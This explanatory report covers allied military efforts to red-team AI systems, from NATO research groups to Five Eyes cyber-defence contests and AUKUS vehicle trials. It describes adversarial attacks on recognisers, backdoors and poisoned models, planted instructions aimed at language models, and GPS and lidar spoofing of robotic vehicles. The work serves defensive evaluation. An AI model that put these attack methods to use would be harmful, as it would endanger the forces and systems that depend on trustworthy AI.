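The missile detector is a hypothetical example, but the warning is still relevant because allied headquarters now also use commercial language models, and buyers can seldom inspect all of the training data.

### Three measures of robustness

To compare two recognisers, or two tests of the same one, scientists need to express robustness as a number. Three measures are common in research on image recognition:

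Clean accuracy = images classified correctly without an attack / all test images

Robust accuracy = images classified correctly under every permitted change / all test images

Attack success rate = images that the attack turns from right to wrong / images classified correctly without an attack

The second measure depends on which changes are permitted. With no limit, the red team could replace the picture of a tank with a picture of a lorry, and every recogniser would score zero. Testers therefore set a bound, usually written ε. Typically, no pixel may become brighter or darker by more than ε steps on a scale of 256. An image x with the correct label y counts as robust if the model f gives f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within that bound.

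Nobody can check every δ, so red teams search for one that fools the model. Even for a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with ε set at 8, each pixel can take 17 values, and the number of possible images has more than 12,000 digits. With white-box access, red teams calculate whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake, move all the pixels a little in that direction, trim any change that exceeds the bound, and repeat. Finding a change that fools the model shows that the image is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might succeed.

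A red team's result is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy. For some models, mathematicians can prove a lower limit by showing that no change within the bound ε alters the model's answer for a given image. These proofs are slow for large models and often succeed only when ε is small.

The following numbers are invented. A drone's recogniser is tested on 200 pictures of vehicles, with ε = 8:

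| Test | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 180 | 90% | – |
| Black-box attack, one afternoon | 135 | 67.5% | 45 of 180, or 25% |
| White-box attack, one month | 54 | 27% | 126 of 180, or 70% |
| Mathematical proof | 30 proved robust | at least 15% | – |

The true robust accuracy on these pictures lies between 15 and 27 per cent. With only the first team's results, the estimate would have been 67.5 per cent. If the 200 pictures are a random sample of what the drone will encounter, the 27 per cent figure also has a sampling error of about six points either way at 95 per cent confidence.

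The owner could retrain the model on attacked pictures, a common defence that often lowers accuracy on clean ones. Suppose the retrained model gets 160 of the 200 right (80 per cent) without an attack and 96 (48 per cent) under the month-long white-box attack. Which model is better depends on q, the share of encounters in which an enemy attacks the recogniser. The old model's overall accuracy is 0.90(1 − q) + 0.27q and the new one's is 0.80(1 − q) + 0.48q, so the new model does better only when q is above about 0.32. But an enemy who learns that the attack works will use it more often, which is an argument for the retrained model even where attacks are still rare.

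The choice of limit on an attack matters as much as the score, because a model can do well under one limit and badly under another. A limit on how much each pixel can change suits an intruder who can alter the picture between the camera and the onboard computer. A printed pattern on a lorry's roof covers only a small part of the picture but can change that part completely, so the natural limit is on the pattern's area. None of the three measures includes the time and cost of preparing the attack, but Bastian's score for SABER includes both.

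These measures would also miss the flaw in the missile detector. If a test used recordings of 1,000 missiles, including ten of the type the detector has learned to ignore, the detector could find the other 990 and score 99 per cent. The attack success rate could even be zero, because the formula excludes anything the model gets wrong without an attack, including those ten missiles. A separate score for each missile type would reveal the flaw if the buyer had recordings of the ignored type, but an enemy would sensibly choose a type the buyer had never recorded.

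Combining models from several countries makes the statistics harder still. Suppose that one ally's software finds vehicles in a picture and another's identifies them, and that each is robust on 60 per cent of the test pictures. The chain is robust on 60 per cent if both fail on the same pictures, but may be robust on only 20 per cent if they fail on different ones. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 36 per cent, but an enemy can pick pictures and patterns that defeat both models at once, and transferability makes this easier. The two owners can narrow the range by testing on the same pictures under the same rule and exchanging the result for each picture, which reveals much more than exchanging two percentages.

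### MITRE's exploratory team

In March 2023 two exploratory teams on AI started work at a meeting in Paris. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, led both. One team worked on speeding up the adoption of AI. The other, under Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville, studied threats to AI systems that a coalition might use. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals for the teams. According to Trifiletti, the security team aimed to share protected information about threats and vulnerabilities, improve defences, and develop red-teaming capabilities and exercises.

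The security team built its work around ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hackers' methods, and breaks an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). ATLAS grew out of a project with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies, and by 2023 more than 80 organisations were taking part.

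In an interview for DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, Liaghati used a fraud in Shanghai to show how the catalogue works. Two people exploited the facial recognition in the city's tax system and stole $77 million over two and a half years. They bought photographs of faces, turned them into moving video and fed this to the identity check in place of live camera footage. An analyst who looked only at the recognition model would see one place to stop the attack, but a list of the steps reveals others, including the sale of the photographs and the software that imitated the camera.

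Liaghati's team was adapting a few cases like this to NATO's own uses of AI. The work is useful for methods because it gives allied staff common terms for discussing an attack, but the evidence came from attacks on industry and civilian government. An attack on a tax office's camera feed shows that this route of attack exists, but not that the link inside a military drone is equally exposed.

The team's first priority was sharing reports of weaknesses. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that even executives at Microsoft and Google felt unable to call a counterpart at a rival and report a weakness that probably affected both companies. MITRE proposed to collect such reports, remove the names and share the lessons. It cited a similar scheme in American aviation, in which airlines and the government pool safety data.

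The comparison with aviation is only partly encouraging, because airlines fly many of the same aircraft and have no enemy trying to exploit their incident reports. A report on a recogniser that only two air forces use is hard to make anonymous, and if MITRE removed enough detail to protect the owner, readers might no longer be able to reproduce the attack. The scheme looks more promising for weaknesses in widely used commercial models, because a warning about such a model does not reveal which ally runs it.

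*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors included Liaghati and Manville, announced a project outside NATO for rapidly sharing incidents that involve attacks on AI. MITRE runs the project through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, with partners that include the security companies AttackIQ and BlueRock. In May 2026 the centre published a second release and described ATLAS, MITRE's own product, as "the definitive knowledge base" of attacks on AI-enabled systems (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026). Allied governments can read what MITRE publishes, but the centre designed the project for its members. It is not publicly known whether NATO has its own protected channel for such incidents.

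### The groups that followed

Liaghati had hoped that the exploratory team would become a three-year research task group, and that seems to have happened. NATO STO still listed the security team, as IST-ET-125, at the start of 2024. The panel planned to start 13 activities that year, including a research task group called AI Assurance & Security (IST-215). Another, IST-214, covered AI adoption and closely matches the second MITRE team. STO does not describe either as a successor, but the subjects and dates fit.

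A third group, IST-221, works on defending machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks. All three groups run from 2024 to 2027, according to the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST PANELİ DEVAM EDEN/PLANLANAN FAALİYETLER*, an undated list of the panel's current and planned work. Final reports may therefore not appear until 2027 or later, at least four years after the first meeting in Paris. A shared way of measuring attacks could still be useful by then, but a list of the latest attacks on language models would probably be out of date.

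The panel's other plans suggest that interest is growing. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists a specialists' meeting on finding and addressing AI vulnerabilities in military applications, IST-241, for 2026–2027, and a group on AI agents for cyber security in coalition networks for 2026–2029. Another group, IST-234, is already working on the exchange of machine-learning models. If allies begin to share models, the 2021 question about hidden flaws will apply to allies' models as well as suppliers'. A recipient who gets the complete model could also attack it with white-box access, which is much more access than a test report gives.

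The exploratory teams also aimed to inform an update of NATO's AI strategy. In the revised strategy, NATO aims to speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability. It also identifies problems with using commercial technology in a military setting and a possible decline in good-quality public data for training models. Such a decline would matter for security because developers who run short of reliable data may turn to sources that are easier to poison. It is hard to tell from outside how much MITRE's teams influenced the strategy.

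The panel's largest public event on the subject was IST-210, a symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems, held in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025. The NATO S&T Journal then invited selected speakers to submit extended papers for a special issue, scheduled for autumn 2026. It asked for substantial revisions, such as new experiments or robustness assessments. The five guest editors include Diane Kotras, who had helped to lead MITRE's team on AI adoption, and researchers from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Canada's defence research agency and the Dutch research institute TNO.

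The journal is open access, but authors must clear each paper for public release with their own authorities. The special issue will therefore contain only papers that the editors selected and governments cleared. If it contains many attacks on public data and few on military equipment, it will be hard to tell whether the symposium had the same balance. It is not clear whether the issue has appeared yet. STO symposia also produce proceedings, and papers from IST-210 may be circulating among member governments at a restricted level.

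### Generative AI

IST-HFM-225, a specialists' meeting in Wachtberg, Germany, covered generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The Human Factors and Medicine panel was a joint organiser, which makes sense because commanders are supposed to question these tools as well as use them. Little about the discussion is public. *Rethinking Trust*, a note by Messier 42, a company that presented there, mentions work on deploying such models securely, presented alongside people from the US Navy office that buys command and communications systems. The company's interests include isolating workloads, which means keeping programs apart so that an intruder who controls one cannot reach the rest. That would limit the damage from a hijacked model but would not stop the hijacking. The note is a supplier's account of its own subject and contains little about what the other participants found.

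Robustness is also harder to define for language models. A picture of a tank is still recognisable after a pixel changes by eight steps, but changing one word in an order can reverse its meaning, so testers cannot simply reuse the bound ε. They can still calculate an attack success rate, such as the share of planted instructions that a model follows, but this figure is easy to misread.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model obeys a planted instruction in 2 per cent of attempts. If an enemy plants 100 messages and each has an independent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a defender might notice the first few dozen. Even so, a rate that looks tolerable for one message may be unacceptable for a tool that reads thousands of intercepted messages a day. A useful test report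 would state both the red team's success rate and how many attempts it had.

The panel is returning to the subject with a second specialists' meeting, IST-238, which the Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists under the title Military Applications of Generative AI 2026.

### Fielded systems and public data

The public NATO work rests on several kinds of evidence of differing strength. The 2021 missile detector is hypothetical. ATLAS records real attacks, some of them on systems in daily use, but the case Liaghati chose for a NATO audience was a civilian one. Kunertova's study for NATO's chief scientist relied on interviews, a workshop and scenarios. It concludes that victory in algorithmic warfare requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum. This is a judgement about what will matter in war, and no test of a recogniser could confirm it by itself.

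Laboratory research can supply measured results, but usually from public datasets, which can differ greatly from field conditions. One example is target recognition from synthetic-aperture radar images. This type of radar, carried by an aircraft or satellite, combines echoes collected along its path into a picture of the ground. Much of the open research on recognising targets in these images uses MSTAR, a set of images of military vehicles that the US armed forces collected in the 1990s. The simplest attack is to alter pixel values in a stored image and see whether the recogniser's label changes.

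An enemy on the ground cannot edit that image. To produce the same effect, they would have to change the radar echoes, perhaps by placing metal reflectors around a tank, and the picture would shift as the aircraft's angle changed. They would also be unlikely to have a copy of the recogniser or a way to send it test pictures, so they would have to rely on transferability. A high attack success rate on MSTAR is good evidence that this type of model has a weakness, but much weaker evidence that an army could exploit it in practice.

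A national laboratory could close part of this gap by testing its own radar and recogniser against reflectors in a field. The result would be more useful to allies than another paper on public images, but the system's owner would have good reason to classify it. An STO group that wants to publish is therefore likely to use public data, because the results of more realistic tests may have to be limited to a small readership. STO's rules allow research task groups to hold field trials, and IST-215 and IST-221 could do so before they finish in 2027. Whether either has done so is not public.

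## What have the Five Eyes defence laboratories studied together?

Defence scientists from the Five Eyes countries also work together outside NATO through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), where they can routinely exchange secret results. Two of their activities are relevant to adversarial testing: a field event in Australia in late 2023, whose results are not public, and a series of open contests in which software attackers and defenders compete over a simulated network. In 2024, the United States, Britain and Canada signed a separate research agreement that includes training AI to defend networks.

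### An arrangement from 1957

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) grew out of an October 1957 declaration by President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan that national self-sufficiency in defence was out of date. Canada joined the two countries at once, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, according to the programme's rulebook, *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009). TTCP covers non-nuclear research, and since 1995 it has been based on a memorandum of understanding between the five defence organisations.

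One senior science official from each country sits on TTCP's governing body, which normally makes decisions unanimously. In 2009 it oversaw eleven groups for fields such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, but none for AI. The list may have changed since. Each group runs standing panels and temporary teams, and TTCP can start a separate initiative for a large subject that involves several groups.

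Scientists may divide a large task between them, or test technology from several countries at one country's range and share the results. They can also set common methods for testing and judging the results.

### What members have to disclose

The rulebook separates "background" information, which a country produced outside the joint work, from "foreground" information, which comes out of that work. If Canada brings an experimental recogniser to a TTCP trial and a British team fools it with a printed pattern, the result is foreground information, and every country taking part in the trial receives it.

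If Canadian testers had found a second pattern at home the year before, that would be background information. Canada would normally share whatever the joint work needed, as far as its own disclosure policy allowed. If the countries were only exchanging information, with no joint work on the subject, Canada could choose what to disclose.

TTCP's definition of science and technology also excludes research and production for a specific weapon system. Scientists may examine particular systems to learn the state of the art, but a full red-team test of the recogniser on a drone Canada already flies could well be out of scope.

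The memorandum requires exchanges to be balanced and of roughly equal value, so a country that always held back should in time receive less. But the balance applies to TTCP as a whole. A country could share work on sonar or armour in return for its partners' AI research and keep its own AI findings to itself.

Members normally exchange information up to Secret level, and Top Secret material if the supplying country agrees. They need the consent of every contributing country to publish a joint report. A single government can therefore block publication, so the small number of public papers is weak evidence of how much the five countries have tested together.

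### Stress tests at Jervis Bay

The AI Strategic Challenge took place at HMAS Creswell, a naval base at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast. More than 150 defence scientists from the five countries ran live experiments and demonstrations there, according to *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024) by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was "to put AI solutions under stress in a representative operational environment" and find their strengths and weaknesses. Members of the Australian navy, army and air force also took part.

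The event had five experimental streams, of which DSTG named four:

- detecting and identifying objects with AI at the "tactical edge", meaning on equipment close to the fighting
- sharing battlefield resources between forces
- helping soldiers on foot to understand what is around them
- adversarial AI

DSTG's photographs show a small eBee TAC drone and uncrewed vehicles from the SWARMS project. A caption in Contact's *AI technology strategic challenge tested* mentions a ground reconnaissance system called DRAGON. The captions don't connect any of this equipment with the adversarial stream.

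Australia did not release the fifth stream's name or any measured result. The public does not know which models the adversarial team attacked, whether it altered images, jammed sensors or poisoned data, how much access it had, or how often it succeeded. The team may have attacked equipment close to service, or only shown that known attacks worked on laboratory models. No later paper from the stream or record of a second event under the same name appears to be public.

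Even so, the joint trial included adversarial AI, only two years after Stanley-Lockman found testing under-represented in military AI cooperation. Everyone in the adversarial stream presumably learned something about how the others attack a model. DSTG stressed how much British and American research its own people had seen, so the benefits may have been uneven.

### DARPA's agreement with Britain and Canada

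In September 2024 DARPA and the British and Canadian defence ministries agreed to do research, development and testing together on AI, cyber security, resilient systems and the "information domain". The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) leads for Britain and Defence Research and Development Canada for Canada. DARPA (2024) said the partners' interests include AI that stays trustworthy when skilled and well-funded adversaries attack it. SABER has a similar subject, but DARPA did not mention SABER or announce a joint red team.

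DARPA mentioned CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments) as a project already under way in the collaboration. DARPA (2022) had announced it two years earlier as an American programme. According to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments*, it was to last four years and had three parts: building realistic networks automatically, learning to defend them while they stay in operation, and listing the paths an attacker could take. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) reports that DARPA was using separate contractors for the simulated networks and the agents, and required the agents' developers to show that the agents work on part of a real network.

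DARPA does not appear to have published official results from CASTLE in 2025 or 2026. *DARPA CASTLE*, a web page by Vardhan, one of the researchers, lists a $6.89 million grant led by Vanderbilt University and papers from 2024 and 2025, including one on a test network for industrial control systems. According to DARPA's *CASTLE*, the agency plans to release datasets from the programme so that others can use them to measure their own defences.

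### How a defending agent learns

TTCP's own contests, the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), show in more detail how such agents work. They use a free simulator called CybORG. The first two involved a small company network and the third a network of drones, as *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains. In CAGE 4, five defending agents protect different parts of a larger military network. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, and simulated staff occasionally let it in by falling for a phishing message.

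The defenders in these contests are often products of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, describe how it works in CAGE 4:

1. The defender receives the security alerts for its part of the network. Some are false, and some intrusions cause no alert.
2. It chooses an action, such as inspecting a computer, removing malicious software, setting up a decoy or restoring the computer to a known good state. Removal takes three time steps and restoration five.
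3. The simulator moves the attacker and the staff, then gives the defenders a shared reward. This is in effect a penalty for completed attacks, lost work and services that staff cannot reach.
4. The training program adjusts the defender's neural network so that actions followed by smaller penalties become more likely.

The score for one run is the sum of the rewards over 500 steps, and the organisers rank defenders by their average score. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A defender that keeps restoring computers may shut out the attacker but will score badly, because restoration interrupts the staff's work.

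The standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its actions from a table of probabilities and does not learn. For example, once it has an ordinary user's account on a computer, it may spend half its turns trying to gain full control and the other half looking for more computers.

Attackers can also learn, with rewards for damage instead of defence. Frazer-Nash (2024), an engineering company that led much of the British research, used trained attackers to measure a defender's "exploitability":

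E = payoff of the best attack found − payoff of the attacker's current method

On the CAGE 2 network, Frazer-Nash reported that E fell from 39.52 to −12.50 after the defender had trained against such attackers, and described the attacker as unable to win. That conclusion is too strong, because a negative E means only that the search found no better attack, and a longer search might find one. E for the best possible attack can never be below zero, since the attacker could always keep its current method.

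These contests also fall short of a full red-team test of AI. The attacker in CAGE 4 breaks into the network that the AI protects, but it cannot forge alerts or poison the defender's training data, both of which a real enemy might try if it knew that an AI was in charge.

### What the scores are worth

Early results were encouraging. The winner of the first contest lost an average of only 8.09 points over 100 steps against the hardest attacker, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Defenders lost 10 points for each step in which the operational server was compromised, so the winner's server was compromised for less than one step per run on average.

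CAGE 4 was harder for learned defenders. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the best of them, which finished fifth, behind programs that followed hand-written rules. British researchers had reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* that learned agents beat rules written by human experts. The results don't conflict, because the networks and rule-writers were different, but together they suggest that learning has no general advantage over hand-written rules yet.

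Most defensive agents trained with machine learning fit only one network layout, so their owners must retrain them when computers join or leave. Dudman and Bull built an agent that can defend network segments of different sizes without retraining. It did about as well as a standard machine-learning agent and used its actions more efficiently.

In the most thorough check, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran the two learned defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and reproduced their published scores. They then gave the attacker new probabilities but no new techniques, so that it tried to gain full control more often, returned to computers it already held and spent more of its time doing damage.

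| Defender | Average score, standard attacker | Average score, harsher attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much. An ally who saw only the first column would have a poor idea of how either would perform against a more determined enemy.

Rice and colleagues also found problems in the scoring. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the published list of rewards. This penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating the two defenders in the first column, so most of the gap reflects how many such orders each gave. If an agent is busy with an earlier action, the simulator ignores the new order but still deducts the point. Chance also affects the scores. Two runs of the same defender on the same networks differed by up to 14.9 points, while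 only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the contest. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained this way that is in everyday use.

### Shared tools and ship systems

The contests have at least given the five countries a common tool and a reason to work on it together. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues present CAGE 4 in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Their team of 30 includes government scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, one of them from the NSA, and researchers from a New Zealand university. Britain's Alan Turing Institute used money from Dstl to correct errors in the CAGE 2 simulator and make a faster version, which *CybORG++* (2024) describes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports experiments with this version. Because the simulators are open,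 outsiders such as Rice and colleagues can find remaining faults.

Britain's own programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, moved closer to military equipment. It ran for four years to March 2025 and spent more than £20 million on research, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*. BAE Systems worked with CASTLE teams to test agents against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts, which addresses the weakness that Rice and colleagues later measured. Other suppliers put a defending agent on a Dstl drone system and worked with Dstl to install one on a replica of a Royal Navy ship's machinery control system. Accenture was to run the programme's first exercise with a human red team. Frazer-Nash reported that the drone agent had worked with the system in its first field trials, but did not say how well any of these agents withstood attack.

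The full text of the 2024 agreement does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Britain would have to tell the United States and Canada about a weakness that such a test exposed in Royal Navy equipment. TTCP's 2009 rules would require Britain to do so only if the test was part of a joint TTCP activity.

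## Which allied field trials put AI-enabled systems under attack?

The public does not know what the adversarial AI team at Jervis Bay attacked. AUKUS has revealed more about a trial held elsewhere in Australia at about the same time, in which Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic vehicles during missions. It is the only AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy since 2023 for which the governments have clearly described attacks on a partner's systems. They have presented the others mainly as proof that the three countries' systems can work together. In 2026, a much larger US Army experiment with troops from all the Five Eyes countries included an enemy force with jammers, but the jamming is only known to have affected video that soldiers were watching.

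### Five vehicles at Cultana

The Australian trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain provided two Vikings, six-wheeled robotic vehicles that can each carry up to 750 kg. The United States provided a Jeep and two Ford Raptors, fitted with an autonomy system that the US Army had developed. A spokesperson for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, gave these details to the defence publication Janes (Savage, 2024).

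The vehicles represented driverless missile launchers and the robots that would accompany them, but carried no weapons. A Raptor is a civilian pickup truck, so the American vehicles were substitutes for equipment that the army might buy later. Any weakness the Australians found would have been in a prototype's autonomy system or sensors, and an owner can reveal that more easily than a weakness in a weapon already in service.

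According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), its scientists carried out the attacks using electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning, navigation and timing, while the vehicles had to complete their missions and stay connected to their network. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance, and states that the trial aimed to find and resolve vulnerabilities in the vehicles and their sensors.

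### What each attack does to a vehicle

Electronic warfare against a robotic vehicle usually means jamming its radio by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. A remotely driven vehicle then stops or follows a preset routine. An autonomous one can carry on, but it may not receive new orders or information about what the other vehicles have detected. A launcher that cannot receive a target is of little use even if it reaches its firing position.

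Satellite navigation can be jammed or spoofed, where spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, and *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, cites a successful attack with a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake, though a strong jammer can still drown them out. The governments have not disclosed which receivers the vehicles at Cultana used.

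A sudden false position is fairly easy to catch. Most autonomous vehicles also carry motion sensors, which their software uses to predict the vehicle's position and check the satellite reading. If a 50-metre gap appears between the two from one second to the next, the software can reject the satellite reading. An attacker therefore does better to move the false position slowly. *GPS-IDS* (2024) describes a test in which a small self-driving rover ran normally for 10 seconds and was then spoofed for 300. If an attacker shifted the position by 10 cm a second over that time, each step would look like ordinary error, but the vehicle would end up 30 metres from its calculated position.

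The false position can also mislead other parts of the software. A lidar maps the surroundings with laser pulses, and the vehicle moves during each scan. Some vehicles use satellite positions to correct for this movement, so spoofing can distort the map in which the AI looks for obstacles. *SoK* also describes an attack that makes a self-driving car look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the picture and run a red light.

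Lasers can attack the sensors directly. A bright enough beam overloads a camera, leaving the recogniser with a white patch instead of a road. Lidar offers the attacker subtler options because it calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

If the attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the vehicle sends its own, the lidar registers an object 15 metres away. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, cites one experiment in which replayed pulses produced two "ghost walls" and another in which injected signals made the lidar ignore real objects. It is not public whether the Australians aimed at cameras, lidars or both.

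Under Bastian's rule for SABER, a jammed radio that only cuts the vehicle off is a conventional failure, while a spoofed position that makes the obstacle detector miss a ditch is an AI failure. TORVICE could have produced both kinds of failure. The governments did not mention printed patterns, poisoned training data or altered models, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as evidence of how well the vehicles' AI withstands them.

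### What the governments published

The three governments announced TORVICE in early February 2024, four months after it ended. They did not say how many missions the vehicles completed with and without attacks, which attacks worked best, or whether anyone fixed a weakness and repeated the test, so outsiders cannot tell how much the attacks reduced the vehicles' performance. The countries may well have exchanged this information privately, since finding and resolving vulnerabilities would have required it.

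The statements are not independent accounts of the trial. The Australian version and US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) share a sentence saying that watching robotic vehicles under attack "accelerates our collective know-how". The Australian version attributes it to Shane Canney and the American one to Peter Shoubridge, both officials in Australian defence science.

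Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said that TORVICE built on work the partners had demonstrated in Salisbury that April, and added, "During this exercise, we performed rigorous red teaming of our autonomous/AI systems". "This exercise" could mean either TORVICE or the April trial. InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, repeated the remark without saying which one Sablon meant.

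Sablon more likely meant TORVICE, because the Australians are known to have attacked the vehicles there and no attacker appears in the official accounts of the April trial. But if Sablon meant the April trial, the partners red-teamed the drones' AI at an event they had presented to the public as a demonstration, and other AUKUS trials may also have included unannounced attacks.

### The rest of the AUKUS series

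| Trial | What the AI and autonomous systems did | Attack on them in official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, England, April 2023 | Found and tracked military vehicles from drones | None, unless Sablon's remark refers to it |
| TORVICE, South Australia, September–October 2023 | Drove robotic vehicles on missions | Electronic warfare, lasers, positioning and timing |
| Project Convergence, United States, 2024 | Found targets for simulated strikes | None described |
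| Talisman Sabre, Australia, July 2025 | Helped to detect and delay a simulated landing | None described |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, England, March 2026 | Searched woodland with groups of drones | None described |
| Maritime Big Play, off California, October 2026 | Coordinated underwater vehicles, among other tasks | Unclear |

More than 70 people took part in the first trial, which Breaking Defense (2023) called a technology demonstration. The targets included British Challenger 2 tanks. Forces News' *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reported that they also included an OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) said the partners were the first in the world to retrain models while the drones were in flight and to run one another's models on their own aircraft.

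Retraining helps when an enemy uses a vehicle that was not in the recogniser's training data. But the trial did not publicly show what happens when an enemy tries to fool the recogniser, for example by covering the OT-90 with a pattern computed for that purpose.

The partners retrained and exchanged models again in 2024 at Project Convergence, an annual US Army experiment. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, several drones from each country shared airspace while a joint team on the ground retrained the AI and loaded it onto the drones. Robert Hunjet, the Australian programme lead, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the partners had been able to "stretch the technology and test its true capability". Neither government described anyone trying to stop the drones.

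The Australian Department of Defence reports that AUKUS systems at Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia, helped to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, with simulated strikes. The landing force was at least a target, but whether it also fought back against the AI, with decoys or jamming, is not public. The department (2025) also reported that the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines from sonar data, and that Australia passed control of a large British underwater vehicle from Jervis Bay back to Britain. The control link worked over a great distance, but as far as is known, nobody was interfering with it.

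The Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain lasted three weeks. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes two weeks of preparation and a third in which the three countries took turns flying missions to test how well they shared data. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) adds that operators flew up to six drones at once, compared with two at earlier events, and that the experiment ended with assessed missions to find the limits of the operators and the technology. The obstacles were dense woodland and almost continuous rain, which make recognition harder but are not deliberate attacks on a model's weaknesses.

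Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, told the department that retraining models in the field and quickly exchanging them through common standards was "a real force multiplier". The same arrangement would also let a poisoned model spread. If an enemy placed decoys where British drones were collecting pictures, the British might retrain on false examples and pass the faulty model to Australian and American drones within hours. A red team could test this by planting a few decoys and seeing whether anyone noticed before the model was shared. The partners have not announced any such test.

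Maritime Big Play, the AUKUS series for uncrewed vessels, comes closer to electronic warfare. At the late-2025 event on Australia's east coast, more than 200 people tried out about 30 technologies. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) mentions an electronic deception system from PentenAmio and GRASSHOPPER, an electronic warfare payload from Advanced Design Technology. Majumdar's *AUKUS partners test Australian EW systems in Maritime Big Play exercise* describes them as part of an effort to build Australian systems that can work alongside British and American forces. The event was in part an adversarial test if the operators used these systems against the partners' own uncrewed vessels, but a trial of the jammers if they aimed them at separate targets.

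It is similarly unclear whether the October 2026 event off San Diego put AI-enabled systems under attack. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) calls it a technology demonstration. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026) announced new payloads for the Ghost Shark and Speartooth underwater vehicles and the Bluebottle surface vessel, some of which were to take part. The British company DAS brought software that lets underwater vehicles divide up tasks among themselves. A DAS consultant said the software made the vehicles more reliable when communications are "degraded or denied" (*UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, Newsroom America, 2026). The obvious test of that claim would be to cut the vehicles' communications without warning and count how many tasks they still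 complete.

### A free-thinking enemy in the Mojave Desert

Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, had the most realistic opponent of any known allied event. Participants faced the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, a US unit that plays the opposing force at Fort Irwin. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies over ten days, and that Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part. The event focused mainly on Next Generation Command and Control, a US Army network that uses AI to help commanders make decisions.

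The army wanted a "free-thinking" opponent, and the opposing regiment destroyed two of one platoon leader's armoured vehicles on the first day. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the site, reports that the regiment's jammers made drone video "wonky" until the soldiers flew higher, out of range. Drones overheated and lost their connections behind ridges. Soldiers mostly flew them much shorter distances than the makers advertise, partly because they shared the airspace with the rest of the division.

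These drone flights made limited use of AI. Some drones could follow a target automatically or return when they lost contact, but soldiers identified the targets themselves from the video. None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to the new network. An Australian and New Zealand battlegroup also flew a small drone at the event, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the enemy jammed it.

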